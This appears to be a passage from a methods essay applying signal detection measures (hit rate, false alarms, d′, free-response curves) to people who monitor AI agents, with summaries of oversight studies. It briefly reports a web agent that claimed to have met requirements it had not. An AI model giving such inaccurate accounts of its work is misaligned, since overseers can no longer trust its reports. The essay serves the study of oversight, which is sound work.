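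Suppose an overseer checks 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, and has a hit rate of .40 and a false-alarm rate of .05. After a warning about automation bias, her hit rate rises to .60. If her d′ is still 1.39, her false-alarm rate has risen to about .13. She now catches 10 more errors but overrules about 74 more correct outputs.

The warning did not improve her ability to recognize an error. Whether it still helped depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, which the Act does not specify. If a miss is 20 times as bad, her best c is about 0, and her c of 0.44 after the warning means she still accepts outputs too readily. If the two mistakes are equally bad, her best c is 2.1, and she was overruling too many outputs even before the warning.

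It would also be difficult to prove after an accident that automation bias had caused it. An overseer who let one wrong output pass may have been too trusting, or she may have used a sensible criterion and been unlucky. Laux and Ruschemeier note that establishing a psychological bias usually takes many decisions, and that people may disagree about what the correct decision was. They expect courts to rely on experts who review the working conditions and records, such as the time the overseer spent on each case. The experts could infer from short checking times that she hardly looked, but not whether her criterion suited the job.

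Compliance advice often assumes that the measures it recommends work. A guide for healthcare facilities, *The EU AI Act*, recommends "explainability dashboards" and set procedures for overriding the AI to reduce automation bias. The evidence on explanations is mixed, which is a reason to test such a dashboard first. Langer, Lazar and Baum say regulators face a choice between checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, and empirical tests, which take far more resources.

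A useful test would measure the hit rate (H) and false-alarm rate (F) before and after the warning or new display is introduced, and compare c with the best criterion for the job. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in H from .40 to .60, the test would need about 95 seeded errors in each period and enough correct outputs to estimate F. Several overseers could share these cases if the aim is to evaluate the warning rather than each person.

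## Monitoring long tasks with no fixed trials

The false-alarm rate F has no clear denominator when someone monitors a continuous process, such as a chemical plant or an AI agent that works on its own for an hour. An overseer who checks 1,000 outputs one at a time makes 1,000 decisions, so a tester can count the sound outputs she passed. Without separate decisions, the tester can still count the errors and the reports, but not the sound moments the monitor let pass. Long tasks also complicate measurement because some errors matter more than others, a correct report can come too late to help, and the monitor chooses what evidence to look at.

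### One run cut three ways

Suppose a hospital has an AI agent move patient records into a new database while a monitor watches for 100 minutes. The agent makes five brief mistakes, each in a different ten-minute period. The monitor interrupts it immediately for four of them. She also interrupts it when nothing is wrong, once in each of two periods without mistakes. The table shows three ways to score this run, treating each period as an error if it contains a mistake and as sound if it doesn't.

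| How the tester divides the run | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 periods of 10 minutes | 4/5 | 2/5 | 1.09 | −0.29 |
| 100 periods of 1 minute | 4/5 | 2/95 | 2.87 | +0.60 |
| 1,000 periods of 6 seconds | 4/5 | 2/995 | 3.72 | +1.02 |

Her behavior is the same in every row, but her d′ more than triples and her measured bias changes from liberal to conservative. Shorter periods add sound cases but no false alarms, so F keeps falling and d′ keeps rising.

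The number of periods can also change how monitors compare. A second monitor who caught three of the mistakes and raised one false alarm would tie with the first at 1.09 if the tester used ten periods, but she would score 2.56 and fall behind if the tester used 100.

### Fixed windows and hourly rates

The simplest fix is to choose one window length before the test and use it for everyone. This assumes that each window contains at most one error and that the monitor responds before the window closes. Long windows can hide the monitor's mistakes. If one of her needless interruptions had come in the same ten-minute window as the error she missed, it would have counted as a hit. Short windows can penalize correct responses. With six-second windows, an interruption ten seconds after an error would fall in a later window and count as a false alarm, and the error would count as a miss.

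The job should determine the window length. If staff have one minute to undo a wrong database entry, one-minute windows make sense. Researchers can use the resulting d′ to compare monitors who watch similar runs, but they should not compare it with a d′ from a test with different windows. If an agent must ask for approval before each action, each request is a trial, so no windows are needed.

Another option is to report false alarms per hour next to the hit rate. The monitor caught 80% of the mistakes and raised 1.2 false alarms per hour, no matter how the tester divides the run. This measure assumes that opportunities for a false alarm grow with time. If one agent works twice as fast as another, false alarms per 100 actions may be a fairer measure.

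Hourly rates are enough to calculate costs. Suppose a miss costs 20 units and a false alarm costs 1. If the monitor misses 0.6 of the agent's three mistakes an hour and raises 1.2 false alarms, her misses cost 12 units an hour and her false alarms 1.2. She should flag more readily as long as doing so catches more than one extra mistake for every 20 extra false alarms. But if one monitor catches more mistakes than another and also raises more false alarms, the tester needs a curve to compare them.

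### Free-response analysis

Radiologists face a similar problem, because a scan has no fixed number of places where a tumor might be. In a free-response test, the reader marks as many suspicious places as she likes and rates each one. As Chakraborty (2013) explains in *A Brief History of Free-Response Receiver Operating Characteristic Paradigm Data Analysis*, a mark counts as correct only if it is close enough to a real abnormality, and any other mark is a false alarm.

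*EXTRACOLONIC FINDINGS*, a study of low-dose CT scans, describes the free-response curve, which plots the share of real abnormalities found against the average number of false marks per case. The vertical axis stops at 1, but the horizontal axis has no upper limit because a reader can always add another false mark.

For an AI agent, a case could be one complete run, and a mark could point to a step in the run's log. The table shows invented results for a monitor who reviews 50 runs containing 40 errors in total.

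| Marks counted | Errors found | False marks | Share of errors found | False marks per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only those she was sure of | 16 | 5 | .40 | 0.1 |
| Also those she thought probable | 26 | 20 | .65 | 0.4 |
| All marks | 32 | 60 | .80 | 1.2 |

As with an ROC curve, a more sensitive monitor has a higher curve, while a monitor who only marks more freely moves along the same curve. Unlike an ROC curve, this method doesn't require counting the moments without an error. It assumes that the runs are of similar length and that the tester has a defensible rule for how close a mark must be to an error to count. For example, if the agent chose the wrong file at step 12 and overwrote it at step 30, the tester must decide in advance whether a mark at step 30 counts.

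Another version scores each run by its highest-rated false mark, so the horizontal axis also stops at 1. If the 60 false marks fell in 30 of the 50 runs, the last point would be at .60. The tester can then calculate an area under the curve, but a monitor who makes one false mark in a run gets the same score for that run as a monitor who makes ten with the same rating.

Runs with many errors can also dominate the results. *Lung nodule detection in chest X-rays using synthetic ground-truth data* describes an analysis that gives each abnormality a weight, with the weights adding up to 1 for each patient. A tester could likewise make the weights of the errors in each run add up to 1, and give serious errors more weight than trivial ones.

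### Errors and responses of different degrees

Fuzzy signal detection allows for partial errors. Parasuraman and colleagues also extended it to graded responses, such as a rating of how serious a problem seems. Their method has four steps:

1. Give each event a degree of error, s, and each response a strength, r, both between 0 and 1.
2. Divide each event among the four outcomes. The smaller of s and r counts as a hit. If s is larger, the difference between them is a miss, and if r is larger, the difference is a false alarm. Whatever remains, which is 1 minus the larger of the two, is a correct rejection.

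3. Add up each outcome over all events. H is the total for hits divided by the total of s, and F is the total for false alarms divided by the total of 1 − s.
4. Calculate d′ and the bias measure from H and F as usual.

Suppose the agent copies a patient's old address, which the tester rates as an error of degree 0.7, and the monitor reports a concern of degree 0.4. The event counts as 0.4 of a hit, because her response matches the error to that degree, and 0.3 of a miss, because she responded too weakly. The remaining 0.3 is a correct rejection, because the event was partly sound, and there is no false alarm. The table shows two more events.

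| Event | s | r | Hit | Miss | False alarm | Correct rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old address copied | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Unusual date format | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Allergy left out | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Total | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

H is 1.4/1.8, or .78, and F is 0.3/1.2, or .25, which gives a d′ of 1.44. Three events are far too few for a real test, but the calculation is the same for 300 events.

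The method assumes that s and r are on the same scale, so that an error of degree 0.7 calls for a response of 0.7. In their air traffic example, Parasuraman and colleagues assign a value of 1 to a collision, 0.9 to a gap of 5 nautical miles and 0.5 to a gap of 10. If s measures seriousness but r measures confidence, the scores can be misleading. A monitor who is 90% sure that she has found a trivial error of degree 0.2 would be scored as making 0.7 of a false alarm, even though she is right.

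Even with matching scales, the fuzzy d′ depends on how people use them. Parasuraman and colleagues give an example in which s runs from 0 to 1 but the responses run only from 0.3 to 0.7. The responses rank every event correctly and correlate above 0.99 with s, yet the formulas give a d′ of only 1.85. Yes-or-no responses also lower d′. If half the events have a degree of 0.7 and half 0.3, a monitor who flags exactly the right half gets a d′ of 1.05. Scores from graded responses therefore should not be compared with scores from yes-or-no responses.

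Fuzzy scoring also leaves the false-alarm rate without a fixed denominator. Adding 100 uneventful minutes to the table, with s and r both 0, would reduce F to .003 and raise d′ to 3.52. Free-response analysis, with serious and minor errors scored separately, is the better starting point for most agent runs. Fuzzy scoring is more useful when people disagree about whether something is an error at all, or when the danger grows gradually.

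Parasuraman and colleagues suggest letting s change over time in such cases, as when the temperature of a reactor core drifts upward. But a rising s does not show whether a report came early enough to help. Suppose the monitor correctly interrupted the agent for four of its five mistakes, but two of those interruptions came after the agent had permanently overwritten a record. She detected 80% of the mistakes but could have prevented the damage from only 40%. The tester should report both percentages.

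### Overseers who choose what to check

In most signal detection experiments, the observer judges evidence shown on a screen, whereas an agent's overseer also has to choose which evidence to examine by deciding which files to open and which tests to run. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used software agents, 12 of them at the researchers' own company. The developers set limits before the agent started, planned with it, watched it work and reviewed the results. One of their shortcuts was to treat passed tests as a guarantee of correct code, but tests that don't cover a particular error give the same result whether or not the error is there.

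Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, followed this process step by step. Thirty-six people each used a coding agent for six short Python tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round the agent produced one correct program, one that failed the required checks because of a defect, and one that passed them despite a "silent" defect. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the code, run it with their own inputs and question the agent.

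In one task, the agent's program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them from a customer's total. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. The table shows how much progress people made with the silent defects.

| Stage reached | Round 1 (36 tasks) | Round 2 (35 tasks) | Both (71 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
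| Did more than the required checks | 33 | 32 | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the requirements | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| Recognized the defect | 11 | 19 | 30 |
| Fixed it | 9 | 17 | 26 |

People fixed 28 of the 71 defects (39%), including two that they fixed without first producing the decisive evidence. Of the 43 failures, 34 happened because the person never produced that evidence. In five, the person produced it but misread it, and in four the person recognized the defect but did not fix it.

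Confidence was nearly the same whether people succeeded or failed. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the final program at 4 or 5 out of 5. Success rates ranged from 8% to 75% across the six tasks, while average confidence ranged only from 3.8 to 4.5. People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. The 16 people who fixed one silent defect but missed the other rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed.

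After the first round, participants saw how their programs had performed. In the second round, they did extra checks about as often but fixed 51% of the silent defects, up from 28%. More of them produced the decisive evidence, and 19 of the 20 who did recognized the defect, up from 11 of 15. Feedback, practice with the tasks, or both may have helped.

A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, though perhaps only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. If the effect is real, it is another problem for fixed windows, because what happens in one window would change how closely people check the next.

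### A clearer display for a web agent

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, examined whether people find more errors when the evidence is easier to reach. They ran three studies of an agent that operates a web browser, each with 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

In the first study, people supervised three tasks at once using the agent's normal display, a long list of actions and screenshots. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the correct answer.

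People also changed their minds about what counted as correct. One participant noticed that the agent had found only five of six recipes and decided that five were "probably good enough". A tester who had defined errors in advance would have scored this as a miss, even though the participant had noticed the omission and accepted it.

The second study compared three kinds of summary of completed tasks. People recognized 39% of wrong answers as wrong with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a cited explanation and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. Each kind of summary was used with different tasks, so task difficulty may explain some of the gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable.

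For the third study, the researchers built a display around the list of requirements and assumptions, with links to the relevant screenshots and text. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the old one. Half the answers in each set were wrong.

| | Old display | New display | Standardized effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
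| Time when people caught an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence, all answers (1–7) | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 (−1.19 to 2.51) |
| Confidence when people accepted a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The averages imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. Accuracy improved only because false alarms fell from two to none among 24 correct answers. With the log-linear correction, the pooled d′ rises from 1.38 to 2.15, but this increase depends on two judgments and is only about as large as its standard error. The study provides no evidence that the new display helped people catch more errors, though it was too small to rule out a useful improvement.

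The extra confidence in wrong answers is more worrying, although its interval barely excludes zero. The researchers had prepared the display by hand from the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a green check mark. The links also led only to evidence that the agent had collected. One participant pointed out that users could check individual facts but not whether the search was complete.

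### Low sensitivity or evidence never gathered

A monitor who never gathers the decisive evidence will have a low measured d′ even if she would recognize the error immediately on seeing it. Let q be the share of errors for which she gathers that evidence, and H₁ her hit rate when she has it. Without it, an error looks the same to her as sound work, so she reports it at her false-alarm rate. Her overall hit rate is

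H = qH₁ + (1 − q)F.

If q is .50, H₁ is .90 and F is .10, then H is .50 and her measured d′ is 1.28. When she has the evidence, her d′ is 2.56. A monitor who always gathers the evidence but has trouble interpreting it could have the same H and F. That monitor needs help interpreting the evidence, whereas she needs to learn what to check.

In most of the failures that Dissanayake and colleagues traced, people never produced the decisive evidence. They produced it for 49% of the silent defects and recognized 86% of the defects they had exposed. That 86% might be lower if everyone had received the evidence, since the people who found it may have been better programmers or had easier tasks. Dissanayake and colleagues did not report a false-alarm rate for the correct programs, so d′ cannot be calculated from their results.

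Failing to gather evidence can reflect a lack of skill. The share of silent defects that people fixed rose from 17% among beginners to 57% among advanced programmers, but was unrelated to experience with AI agents. Knowing what might go wrong is part of the ability to detect errors. Effort also affects how much people check. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and did not seem to deserve much checking, which resembles stopping a search early when targets are rare. A low q may therefore be a sensible response to the time and effort that checking takes, and the tester should compare the time saved with the harm from the errors missed.

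To tell these causes apart, the tester should seed errors and list in advance what evidence would expose each one. The record should include every file the monitor opens, every test she runs with its inputs and results, and the time of each report. It should cover error-free runs in the same detail, including any correct work she changes. If she reports nothing, the tester can check whether the evidence of the error ever appeared on her screen.

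The tester should also ask the person how likely the agent's original work is to contain an error. Dissanayake and colleagues asked how confident people were in the final program. That confidence should be high both when the agent made no mistake and when the person has repaired one, so the ratings can't be used to draw an ROC curve for detecting the agent's errors.

Logs miss some checking, because a monitor can find a defect just by reading the code. People who fixed silent defects spent 62% of the task without typing, compared with 43% for those who missed them. Neither eye movements nor heart measurements reliably distinguished the two groups. A follow-up test can fill part of this gap. After the monitor has finished, the tester shows her the decisive evidence for each error she missed, mixed with similar evidence from sound runs, and asks her to judge each item. If she now recognizes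 most of the errors and raises few false alarms, her main problem was finding the evidence. If she still can't tell them apart, looking harder will not help.
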